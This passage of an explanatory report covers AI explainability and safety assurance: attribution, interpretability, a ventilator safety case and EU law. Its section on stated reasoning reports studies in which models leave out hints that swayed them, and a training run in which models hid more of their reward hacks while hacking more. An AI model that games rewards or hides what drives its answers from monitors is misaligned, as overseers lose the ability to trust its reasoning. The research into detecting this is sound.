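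Anyone with access to the model can check this sentence by entering the new figure, so counterfactuals are unusually easy to verify. But the sentence covers only one change to one application, and another measure of distance might have produced advice about income instead. A counterfactual can also be faithful but useless, for example if it tells the applicant to be ten years younger. *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) uses such advice to argue that faithfulness alone does not make an explanation useful. Developers can prevent the search from changing age, but only if they anticipate the problem.

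With a language model, the input is a prompt and the change is an edit to its wording. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automates this kind of experiment. The system collects 30 responses to each of many prompts, picks out surprising behaviour, and has an AI investigator try 5 to 15 edits to find what drives it. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B was explaining a piece of code and misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min", although the code did not use them that way. When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in one of 30 responses. A full investigation costs one or two dollars. Karvonen and colleagues trust the measured effect of each edit but not the investigator's written summary, which may miss other causes.

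### Reading a network's internals

Attribution and counterfactual methods can explain a model using only its inputs and outputs. Other methods start from its activations, the numbers each layer produces while the model processes an input.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the input from these activations. To build one for a pedestrian detector, researchers might record the detector's activations on thousands of images labelled "rain" or "dry", then train the probe to predict the label from the activations. Given the activations for a new image, the probe returns a label or a probability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, describes a wave of probing between 2016 and 2019, when researchers tested whether a layer's activations contained information such as word classes or sentence length. A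 successful probe proves that the information is present but not that the network uses it. The pedestrian detector's activations might contain information about the weather that no later layer uses.

A probe finds only what its makers thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders look for features nobody has specified in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, which learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

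h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₖdₖ

In this formula, h is the activation, each d is a direction in the dictionary, and each a is the strength of that direction on this input. "Sparse" means that most strengths are zero. Researchers then collect the texts that activate each direction most strongly, and often have a language model write a label for the direction, such as "legal language". The person receives a list of the active directions with their labels.

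This can go wrong in several ways. The sum is only approximate, so it omits some of the activation. A label can be too broad or wrong. Developers must also choose how sparse to make the dictionary, and Moshkovitz and colleagues complain that nobody has formally connected this choice to what the result explains. The survey by Barez and colleagues lists other problems, including features that never activate, duplicate features, and dictionaries that differ when researchers repeat the training from another random starting point.

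A circuit is an account of how several internal parts work together to produce a behaviour. Researchers trace which parts pass information to which, then disable or alter them to see whether the output changes as the account predicts. Jack Lindsey and colleagues did this for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. They found features that worked like entries in a lookup table, roughly "something near 36 plus something near 60", alongside others that did arithmetic. The result is a diagram of these parts, which usually takes an expert to read.

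### Stated reasoning

Reading the model's own reasoning takes no expertise and no extra software. The user asks a question and either tells the model to think step by step or uses a model already trained to do so. The model writes a little text at a time, and everything it has written so far affects what it writes next. The user gets a series of steps in ordinary language, followed by an answer.

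A model can use an intermediate result it has written down in its next step, so the text can be part of the computation as well as an account of it, unlike a heat map. But the model does not have to use what it has written. When Lindsey's team asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, the model described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one, and did not mention the lookup features.

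Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, retell this example and set out what faithful reasoning would require. The conclusion has to depend on each step, and the steps have to include every important cause of the conclusion. The text may omit the network's unimportant calculations. They also want the reasoning to be logically sound, although they concede that when a model reasons badly, a faithful account of its reasoning would be unsound.

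One of their examples is a right-angled triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 centimetres. A model asked for the perimeter might wrongly write that the third side is 16, then add 5, 12 and 13 to get the correct answer of 30. A reader who followed the written steps would get 33, so some calculation outside the text must have produced the 13.

Many researchers nevertheless treat a model's stated reasoning as an account of how the model works. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 recent papers that used stated reasoning, and estimated that 21.7 percent relied on it in this way, either in their method or in an argument for safety. The estimate for papers on medical AI was 14 out of 35.

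### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

Researchers test a method's explanation of a large network by working out what would follow if it were right and checking whether that happens, because nobody has the true explanation to compare it with.

One way to test an explanation method is to randomise the model. If a heat map reflects what a network has learned, replacing the learned weights with random numbers should change the map. Julius Adebayo and colleagues tried this in 2018 on saliency methods, which mark influential pixels. Plain gradients passed, but the maps from some widely used methods hardly changed, because they mostly traced the edges of objects in the picture. A doctor could have found such a map convincing even though it came from a network with random weights. The test can only eliminate bad methods, since a map can depend on the weights and still mark the wrong pixels.

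Another way to test an explanation is to remove the features it rates highest. If a heat map is right, blanking out the pixels it highlights most should worsen the prediction more than blanking out others. But a photograph with blanked-out pixels is unlike anything in the training data, and the prediction may get much worse for that reason alone. Some researchers therefore remove the pixels from the training images too and retrain the network. This solves the problem, but they are then testing a different network from the one they wanted to explain.

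Researchers can test accounts of a network's internals more directly, by intervening on the part in question. If a feature represents legs, suppressing it should make a detector miss more pedestrians but not more lorries. Karimi considers this a rare case of exact causal discovery, because a researcher can record and reset every value in a network, which nobody can do with an economy or a patient. He adds that a network has far too many values for a person to follow, so someone still has to group them into larger parts people can understand.

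Similar tests exist for stated reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes two kinds. Researchers can make a model answer early or delete some of its steps to test whether it needs them, or insert an error to test whether the text constrains what comes next. If the model reaches the same answer despite a wrong step, that step probably had little to do with the answer.

Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that tests like these measure different things, and that a method can pass some and fail others. Researchers have argued for years over whether particular methods are faithful, partly because they used different tests.

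Karvonen and colleagues avoid part of this dispute by judging explanations on whether they help someone predict the model's behaviour. They gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour in the transcript. They already knew the answers from experiments. In some trials, Opus 4.8 could also use a sparse autoencoder or one of two newer tools that describe activations in words. None of the three tools improved its predictions for either of the two models studied. Predictors from OpenAI and Google produced the same result.

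The tools supplied relevant information, but it misled the predictor about as often as it helped. They usually identified both what the edit would change and the behaviour in question, without connecting the two. For edits that did change the behaviour, one tool's descriptions included the causal link only 0.6 percent of the time. The test was demanding because Opus 4.8 could already learn a lot from the transcript. It also excluded methods that intervene on the network. The same kinds of tool have helped auditors find behaviour that researchers had hidden in a model. Still, the result suggests that a description of what a network represents often explains little about why it behaves as it does.

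### Impossibility results for feature attribution

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that no method in one large class of attribution methods can avoid failures like these. The class includes every method that is both complete and linear. A method is linear if, when a model adds up a separate effect for each feature, it gives each feature the credit it would have got by itself. SHAP meets both conditions, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the slopes along a path from the baseline to the input.

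A model with a single feature is enough to see the idea. Suppose predicted risk depends only on debt, the baseline is no debt, and an applicant owes £10,000. Completeness then fixes the credit as the risk at £10,000 minus the risk at zero. Two quite different models can give the same result:

| Debt | Risk in model A | Risk in model B |
|---|---|---|
| £0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| £5,000 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| £9,000 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
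| £10,000 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Debt has an attribution of 0.4 in both models. But if the applicant pays off £1,000, her predicted risk falls in model A and rises in model B. The attribution depends on what the models predict at zero debt, while she needs to know how their predictions change near £10,000.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this is possible for any input, any credit and any local behaviour, as long as the type of model is flexible enough, which neural networks normally are. They express the consequence through two probabilities. Suppose a user wants to know whether more debt lowers the risk. Sensitivity is the chance that she concludes it does when it does, and specificity is the chance that she does not conclude this when it doesn't, each taken for the least favourable model. For any rule that uses only the credits,

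specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

She could do as well by tossing a coin, which gives 0.5 for each. Researchers drew such a conclusion in a study of cancer trials, where they took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an entry requirement had no effect on patients' survival, an inference the theorem does not allow.

The result is about the worst case, and networks trained on real data might behave more simply than the counterexamples. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, three of them image datasets. They tested whether a user could use attribution scores to work out which way to change a feature, or if the model was sensitive to it at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the area around the input, such as gradients and LIME, sometimes did much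 better on tabular data, but on images they were also no better than guessing.

They propose deciding exactly what one wants to know and then testing the model for it repeatedly. Suppose the output can never change faster than the input, and an engineer wants to know whether changing a feature by up to 5 percent can move the output by more than 1 percent. By their formula, five random trials detect such an effect more than 90 percent of the time. Testing ten features at once, like the pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, takes about 20,000 trials, though a computer can run them unattended. The method is a form of behavioural testing, which safety engineers already use, and in this case it works better than a purpose-built explanation.

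Feature rankings have another limit when features are correlated. Income and rent might be so closely correlated that a bank could train two equally accurate models, one relying mainly on income and the other on rent. A faithful ranking would have to differ between the two models, so a customer's explanation could change after routine retraining even if the decision about her did not. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking in such cases can be faithful, stable and complete at once, where a complete ranking places every feature above or below every other. A bank could declare income and rent tied, which would be stable and arguably more honest, but the ranking would no longer be complete.

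### How often stated reasoning leaves out the cause

To measure how often a model's stated reasoning omits what influenced its answer, researchers need to know the influence, so they introduce one themselves. They ask a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint was probably the reason, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it. In the best-known study, from 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 percent.

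Results since then have varied widely. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 models with published weights on 498 questions, using six kinds of hint. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7 percent of cases for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest rate, and 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest. Training method mattered more than model size, and the type of hint also mattered. Models acknowledged going along with the user's opinion 53.9 percent of the time, the second-lowest rate among the six types.

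Young also searched for keywords that refer to the hints, which appeared in about 87.5 percent of the models' working but only 28.6 percent of their final answers. He interprets this as models recognising the influence and then suppressing it. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the working. Either way, someone who sees only the final answer gets a much less complete account.

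The exact percentages are uncertain, since Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Hints in exam questions are also artificial, and critics have argued that these tests exaggerate unfaithfulness. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) comes a little closer to ordinary use. It tested 15 models on cues about preferences, which appeared either in the user's message or in material returned by a software tool. All 15 were more likely to follow a cue without mentioning it when it came from the tool. They were usually also more likely to do so when the cue was implied instead of stated. The finding about tools matters for AI agents, which get much of their information that way.

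Training can make omissions more common. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Google, 2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that put pressure on the reasoning text itself. At the start, the model left 11.2 percent of its reward hacks unmentioned. Reward hacks are shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly. By the end, the unmentioned share had risen to 36.4 percent. Signs of hacking in the model's solutions had increased while mentions of hacking had fallen by 61 percent, so anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought it was improving.

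Stated reasoning can be informative even when it is incomplete. Anthropic reports that the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 is a good reflection of what the model goes on to do. This is compatible with the hint experiments, because reasoning can show what a model plans to do without showing what prompted the plan. Someone monitoring the model may need only the plan, but a patient who wants to know why a model recommended a drug needs the cause.

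### Three accounts of one small network

Large language models are hard to explain partly because of their size. Researchers have studied networks small enough that they could hope to explain everything in them, but even then a careful explanation can turn out to be incomplete.

The networks learn to combine rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 such rearrangements, and doing one after another always has the same effect as some single rearrangement. Mathematicians call such a system a group. Each network receives two rearrangements and must output the one that combines them. It has a single hidden layer, and there are only 14,400 possible input pairs.

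*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) concluded that the network represents each rearrangement as a matrix (a grid of numbers), multiplies the matrices, and compares the product with each possible answer. The paper gave four kinds of evidence for this. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander and colleagues, 2023) studied the same task and described a different algorithm, in which each neuron sorts rearrangements into blocks called cosets, for example by where the first object ends up, and the neurons together narrow down the answer. It warned that researchers should treat any proposed mechanism as a theory until it has been thoroughly tested.

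Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both teams had identified real patterns but had not fully explained the network. The matrices shuffle a small set of learned vectors, which in the main example are five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions. This structure explains why each team saw the pattern it did. The first account had not explained how the neurons carry out the multiplication. The second had left open many choices that determine whether the network works at all, and had omitted its bias term.

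Wu and colleagues also proposed a stricter test: turning an explanation into a proof. A program uses the explanation to build an idealised network, works out how far the real one can deviate from it, and calculates a minimum accuracy that the real network must have. A good explanation should make this faster than trying every question. For the 100 networks they trained, trying every question took an average of 2.2 seconds per network, and using their own explanation cut this to 0.75 seconds. Their explanation guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 percent for 45 of the networks, but guaranteed nothing for roughly half. Many of those departed from the explanation in ways the researchers could identify. The coset explanation guaranteed nothing for any of the 100 networks.

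A failed proof is weak evidence against an explanation, because the calculation may just have been too pessimistic. But Wu and colleagues also found a weakness in interventions, the more usual test. They took a network that the coset account could not describe and repeated the interventions that Stander and colleagues had used to check that account. The results still appeared to support it. A wrong explanation may therefore pass this kind of test, even though interventions can refute some explanations.

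Explaining these networks has no practical value for safety, since anyone can test all 14,400 questions in about two seconds. But the difficulty of explaining them matters for networks that can't be tested exhaustively, such as those in driving systems. Three teams needed nearly two years to explain half of these networks, so an engineer should want strong evidence that an explanation of a driving system is correct before using it to justify skipping tests.

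### How the field judges its own work

Moshkovitz and colleagues examined 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024 to see how much effort researchers put into checking explanations. They found that 77 percent of the papers proposed a new method, while 11 percent formally defined what the explanation was supposed to achieve. About 56 percent reported a test of faithfulness, but only 11 percent included a study with users. The researchers used a language model to extract these figures, and its answers matched theirs on 88 percent of a small sample they checked by hand. The survey leaves out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common, so it describes machine learning research better than it describes explainability research as a whole.

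They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Twenty-four had used feature attribution, across 16 techniques. Respondents more often chose a method because it was easy to use (18 people) or popular (16) than because it had rigorous research behind it (10). Fifteen did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and eight had not tested faithfulness or had assumed it. Twenty wanted to increase trust, which had also been DARPA's aim.

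Safety engineers have a clearer measure of success. An emergency brake works if it keeps collisions below a tolerable rate, and a new sensor is worth adding if it lowers that rate enough to justify its cost. Measuring the rate can be extremely difficult, but its purpose is clear. An explanation can be faithful, stable and easy to read without anyone knowing whether it has prevented any errors. Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to name a task, such as finding a bug, and then measure whether people do it better with the explanation. That would bring the field much closer to how safety engineers think.

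Moshkovitz and colleagues answer arguments for continuing to put new methods first. Some researchers say that current methods are too flawed to build foundations on and should be discarded for others. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that the foundations they want are clear goals and ways of evaluating methods, which would apply to future methods too. Others say that quick experiments help practitioners now, whereas theory may take years. The reply is that shared principles save more time in the end by keeping people out of dead ends. This is their weakest answer, because 26 of the 34 people in their own survey said that explanation methods had helped them moderately or significantly. Moshkovitz and colleagues caution that satisfied users may have been more willing to respond, and that people can be enthusiastic about explanations they have misunderstood.

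The third argument is that deep learning also began with methods that worked before anyone could say why, and that theory followed. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that deep learning had a clear signal of progress, because its predictions measurably improved, and that explainability has none. This answer is more persuasive, although the prediction test that Karvonen and colleagues ran shows that researchers can create such a signal. Moshkovitz and colleagues do not want work on new methods to stop. They criticize methods whose makers promise they will be useful to someone, but exempt research on network internals that aims only at scientific understanding.

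## Explanations in safety cases, standards and law

In a safety case, an explanation has to support a particular claim about the system. A reviewer can then ask whether it does, and whether other evidence would support the claim better. This gives the explanation the kind of definite purpose that Moshkovitz and colleagues wanted. Standards and laws also set purposes for explanations, some of which have little to do with preventing harm.

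### Claims, argument and evidence

A safety case starts from the claim that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers divide this claim into narrower ones until evidence can support each directly. They also write an argument that the narrower claims together establish the broad one.

For the automatic emergency brake, the broad claim might be that cars with the brake hit pedestrians less often than some tolerable rate, on dry and wet roads. The narrower claims might be that the engineers have found all the serious hazards, that the network detects pedestrians at least 24 metres away, and that the brake switches itself off in snow. Test results would support the detection claim, but they would support the broad claim only if the test scenarios resemble real roads and the car brakes as hard as the engineers assumed. A good safety case states such assumptions so that reviewers can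 challenge them. Engineers often draw the argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, with rectangles for claims, circles for evidence, and a diamond under any claim that still needs support.

Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, which killed 167 people. But a safety case does not guarantee safety. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died, although engineers had recently completed a safety case for it. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the engineers had missed the dangers behind the fire, largely because the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway". People who write safety cases usually want the system approved, which can lead them to overlook dangers, and a convincing but unfaithful explanation can make this more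 likely.

### The ventilator study

In *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2021) built a partial safety case for a medical model to see where explanations would help. The team included an intensive care doctor, Tom Lawton.

Patients who cannot breathe unaided need a tube in the windpipe, connected to a ventilator. If doctors remove the tube too early, a step called extubation, they may have to put it back urgently. Leaving it in too long causes needless discomfort and prolongs the risk of complications such as pneumonia. The researchers trained a convolutional neural network on intensive care records to predict, from 25 features, whether a patient would be ready for extubation in the next hour. Their safety requirement was that this prediction should be "timely".

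Testing for "timely" requires first deciding how early is too early, and clinicians may not agree on that. Jia and colleagues think explanations can help here, because clinicians can look at what a model relies on and judge whether that makes sense, even when engineers cannot write down exactly what the model should do.

The network's AUC was the evidence that the model performs well, so that claim needed no explanation of the model. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who is ready for extubation above a randomly chosen patient who is not. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. The network scored 0.923, while logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and which many people consider interpretable, scored 0.827. The AUC doesn't measure how often a model would recommend removing a tube too early, because that also depends on the threshold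 for recommending extubation.

#### Choosing the training data

The researchers were unsure whether to train on patients whose extubation had failed, meaning that doctors had to put the breathing tube back within 48 hours. Doctors may have removed some of those tubes too early, so the records could teach the network to make the same mistake. The researchers trained one network with these patients and one without, and overall accuracy differed only slightly. They then randomly picked one test patient on whom the networks disagreed. The network trained without the failed extubations correctly predicted that this patient should stay on the ventilator, while the other predicted that the patient was ready to come off it.

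To find out which training examples were responsible, they used influence functions. These estimate how the loss on a test patient would change if one training example counted for slightly more:

influence of z on t = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is the training example, t is the test patient and L is the loss. ∇L(z) lists how fast the loss on z changes with each of the network's parameters. H describes how sharply the average training loss curves around its minimum. −H⁻¹∇L(z) estimates how the parameters would change if z counted more in training, and multiplying by ∇L(t) converts this into a change in the loss on the test patient. A positive result means z makes the prediction for this patient worse. With this estimate, engineers don't have to retrain the network once for every example they want to remove.

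Three of the 15 most harmful examples came from patients with failed extubations. Among the most influential examples from such patients, more were harmful than helpful. The researchers left them all out and used this result in the safety case to support the claim that training had reflected the safety requirement.

The evidence is weak. Typically 10 to 20 percent of extubations fail, so three in 15 may be close to what chance would produce. The network trained on failed extubations had also got the test patient wrong, which makes it less surprising that some of those examples turned out to be harmful. The researchers already had both networks and could have compared them on every patient where they disagreed. This behavioural test would have given better evidence for the decision. Influence functions can add a short list of suspicious records for a clinician to read, which is useful when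 nobody knows which part of the data is at fault.

#### Checking the model against clinical knowledge

The next claim was that the network relies on factors that make clinical sense. The researchers used DeepLIFT, a feature attribution method that compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input, and averaged the scores over the dataset. The five highest-ranked features were the patient's level of sedation or agitation, the fraction of oxygen in the supplied air, the type of ventilation, and two measures of airway pressure. Ethnicity, gender and age scored near zero. The clinicians they consulted and the published guidance on weaning patients from ventilators supported this ranking.

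They preferred a ranking to a set of extracted rules because clinicians find it easier to agree on which factors matter than on exact rules. They cite evidence that clinicians may distrust a rule even when it is right about every test case.

This is the strongest use of an explanation in the study, because engineers could not have got the same information from AUC. But the ranking depends on the reference input, which here was an imaginary patient with the lowest recorded value of every feature. A score near zero also does not prove that the network ignores gender. Engineers could test that more directly by changing the recorded gender and running the network again.

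The ranking also gives outsiders reason to suspect a problem that the researchers did not pursue. Hospital records show when staff removed a tube, but not when the patient could first have managed without it. Several of the top features are settings that staff adjust as they prepare a patient for extubation, so the network may partly be detecting a decision that doctors have already made. That would produce a high AUC without giving doctors new information. The top features would still agree with clinical practice in that case, so the agreement is less reassuring than it looks.

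#### Robustness, for one patient

The last claim was that small changes to the input would not flip the prediction. The researchers took a 78-year-old woman whose score was 0.93, where a score above 0.5 means that ventilation should continue. They used the program DiCE to search for altered versions of her data that the network would classify as ready for extubation, keeping fixed features such as her age unchanged. It found three, with scores of 0.44, 0.17 and 0.36. In each, she had completed a breathing trial and the ventilator was maintaining a lower pressure in her lungs. At least five of the 25 features had to change, which the researchers took as a sign of robustness.

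Jia and colleagues say that one patient is not enough to support the robustness claim, which they mark as unfinished. They suggest searching for counterfactuals from many patients and turning the distances into a robustness score. Even that would not establish the claim, because a counterfactual shows only that a particular change flips the prediction. The claim is that no smaller change would flip it, and the search may have missed one. Engineers would need a mathematical proof or a search designed to find the smallest change.

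Here is how the evidence fits the claims:

| Claim | Evidence in the study | Explanation used |
|---|---|---|
| The data are suitable | Not covered | None |
| The choice of model balances performance and explainability | AUC of six kinds of model | None, but suitable explanation methods had to exist |
| Training reflected the safety requirement | Influential examples for one patient | Influence functions |
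| The software is correct and gives repeatable results | Not covered; ordinary software checks would do | None |
| The model performs well | AUC of 0.923 | None |
| The model relies on sensible clinical factors | Feature ranking, literature, clinicians' judgement | DeepLIFT |
| Small changes do not flip predictions | Altered versions of one patient | Counterfactuals |

The researchers conclude that explanations are valuable but insufficient, partly because there is no agreed way to measure their quality. A safety case that relies on an explanation must therefore also justify the method used. Explanations also describe what a model does, not whether it should do it, and in this study clinicians had to make that judgement. The safety case also needs code analysis, test coverage and often a clinical trial. The researchers have not used the network in a hospital, and they warn against using it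 on patients on the basis of their results.

### Must a high-stakes system be understandable?

The philosopher Alex John London thinks a model like this one could be acceptable without any explanation. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), he points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and that they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder although its mechanism isn't settled. They do so because trials show these drugs help. London argues that medicine's theories about mechanisms are often incomplete or mistaken, so careful testing is a better guide than a plausible explanation. Insisting on explainability could therefore harm patients when it makes a model less accurate.

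Medicine has plenty of cases that support him. In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because these predict sudden death after a heart attack. The mechanism was clear and the drugs did suppress the irregular beats, but a large trial then found that patients on two of these drugs were more than twice as likely to die as patients on a placebo.

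The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin takes the opposite side in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She objects that post-hoc explanations cannot be fully faithful, an argument that Afroogh and colleagues share. Her more original argument is that when the data consist of meaningful features, as medical and criminal records do, a carefully built interpretable model is usually about as accurate as an opaque one. Her best-known example is a model that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Florida, these three rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use. Rudin proposes that nobody should use an opaque model for a high-stakes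 decision when an interpretable one performs equally well.

The ventilator study gives Rudin's position mixed support. Choosing logistic regression would mean ordering about 17 pairs of patients in 100 wrongly instead of eight, which might harm some patients. But logistic regression matched a support vector machine (0.826) and beat an ordinary neural network (0.784) and a random forest (0.748), all of which are harder to follow, so opacity alone did not improve performance. The study compared only two interpretable models, logistic regression and a decision tree, and a better one might have narrowed the gap. Jia and colleagues accept Rudin's rule in principle, since they too would prefer an interpretable model that performed similarly.

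London's standard is also harder to meet than it sounds. An AUC from old records doesn't measure what happens to patients, as a drug trial does. To meet his standard, a hospital would have to show that patients do better when doctors use the network, for example because fewer of them need the tube again. The comparison with drugs is also imperfect, because a drug is the same molecule in every hospital, while a model can fail in a hospital with different ventilators or habits, and each retraining changes it slightly. Trials, like all testing, are poor at finding rare harms.

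*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes an older case that shows what a test on records can miss. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. A neural network scored an AUC of 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77, almost the same gap as in the ventilator study. But a rule-based model trained on the same data had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Patients with asthma did die less often in the records, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. If a hospital had used the prediction to send low-risk patients home, patients with asthma could have died. The neural network had probably learned the same pattern, which would have improved its accuracy on the records. The researchers gave up the network because they feared it had also learned other dangerous patterns they could not see. Caruana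 and colleagues later built an interpretable model for pneumonia that was about as accurate as the best opaque models they tried, and doctors could find the asthma effect in it and remove it.

A trial would probably have exposed the asthma rule too, but only by putting patients at risk. This suggests having people read the model, or an explanation of it, to remove obvious dangers before a trial tests whether the model helps. London's argument holds for a model that has passed such a trial, but it is much weaker for one that has only done well on historical data, which is true of many medical models.

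### Separate entries in the official frameworks

Official frameworks mostly treat safety and explainability as different properties and include both, but do not specify how much of one can replace the other. The voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists "safe" and "explainable and interpretable" as two of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. It defines a safe system as one that does not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. NIST warns that the characteristics can conflict and mentions a possible trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

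The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has separate documents on safety engineering and explainability. *Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) covers AI that performs a safety function. It also covers the approach Winther and Fredriksen favour, in which conventional devices keep AI-controlled equipment safe. It treats a system's degree of transparency and explainability as one source of risk, alongside others such as the environment and the maturity of the technology. *ISO/IEC TS 6254* (2025) describes what different groups want from explanations and which methods might provide it.

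Aviation goes furthest in connecting safety engineering with explainable AI. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), in its 2024 guidance for machine learning, separates explanations for engineers and accident investigators from explanations for the pilots and controllers who use a system. The engineers' explanations help to assure the model, while the users' explanations belong with human factors such as workload and display design. EASA also recognizes that engineers may not be able to explain a model well enough. They may then have to limit the remaining risk by other means, such as having a conventional system monitor the AI.

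### The EU AI Act in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act turns some of these distinctions into legal duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, such as credit scoring and recruitment. Annex I covers products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices. The relevant duties are:

| Article | Duty |
|---|---|
| 9, risk management | The provider must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life |
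| 13, transparency | The organisation using the system must be able to interpret its output and must receive instructions |
| 14, human oversight | People must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | The system must perform consistently and withstand errors and attacks |
| 86, right to explanation | A person affected by a decision can ask what part the system played in it |

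Articles 9 and 15 are mainly about safety engineering, and a provider could do most of what they require without explaining the model. Article 13 is about helping the organisation that uses the system understand it. Article 14 combines the two, requiring that overseers understand the system so that they can intervene. It also requires them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

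Articles 9 and 13 to 15 do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU adopted an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. That law postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2028 for Annex I systems, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The ventilator network would probably fall under Annex I as medical software, so its makers would have until 2 August 2028 to comply.

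Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the new law did not postpone it. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which reproduces the amended timetable, still gives 2 August 2026 as the general starting date. Formally, the right to an explanation therefore already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and the provision that classifies those systems as high-risk does not apply until December 2027. The amended text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, also generally exempts high-risk systems that reach the market before the high-risk duties begin, unless their designs change significantly after that date. Public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030. A bank with an older scoring model could argue that its customers have no claim under Article 86, and no court has settled the matter.

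The scope of Article 86 also suits a law meant to help people challenge decisions about themselves, but makes little sense for a safety measure. The article excludes AI used as a safety component in road traffic, electricity supply and other critical infrastructure, as Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out. It also doesn't cover most medical devices. A rejected loan applicant could therefore use it, but a patient on a ventilator could not, even though a wrong prediction could do the patient much more harm.

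Aviation has its own law, and the amended text on EUR-Lex requires the European Commission to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes rules for AI safety components in aircraft. Those requirements include risk management, transparency, oversight and robustness, but not Article 86.

### Explanation as a means of contesting a decision

European data protection law already gives some people a right to an explanation, and that right does not depend on Article 86. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case brought by an Austrian woman. A mobile phone company had refused her a contract costing about ten euros a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. She asked how the assessment was made, and Dun & Bradstreet resisted, arguing in part that its method was a trade secret.

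Under that law, the GDPR, people subject to automated decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court held that this gives them a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to their data. A complicated formula or a list of every step would not be enough, because most people could not understand either. The court suggested that a company might explain how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests. The ruling answered much of the question lawyers had argued over since 2016, at least for decisions covered by the GDPR's rules on automation.

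The court tied this right to other rights in the same regulation that let people give their point of view and contest an automated decision. Lawyers and philosophers call the aim of letting people challenge decisions contestability. Contestability requires an explanation even from a company whose model is nearly always right, since the applicant may be one of the exceptions or may think the criteria are unfair.

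Contesting decisions can also help to prevent failures. If a hundred applicants see from their explanations that the bank has recorded their address histories wrongly, and they complain, the bank learns of a fault that its own tests missed. A fair chance to object is enough for contestability, but complaints are a poor way to find dangerous errors because they depend on people having the time and confidence to make them. Contesting a prediction also cannot undo the harm to a patient whose breathing tube doctors removed too early.

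### How frontier developers argue that their models are safe

Developers of the most capable AI models have started making arguments like those in safety cases. Their task is harder than the ventilator team's, because the same model may write software, advise patients and run experiments, and nobody has a complete list of what could go wrong. They worry especially about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

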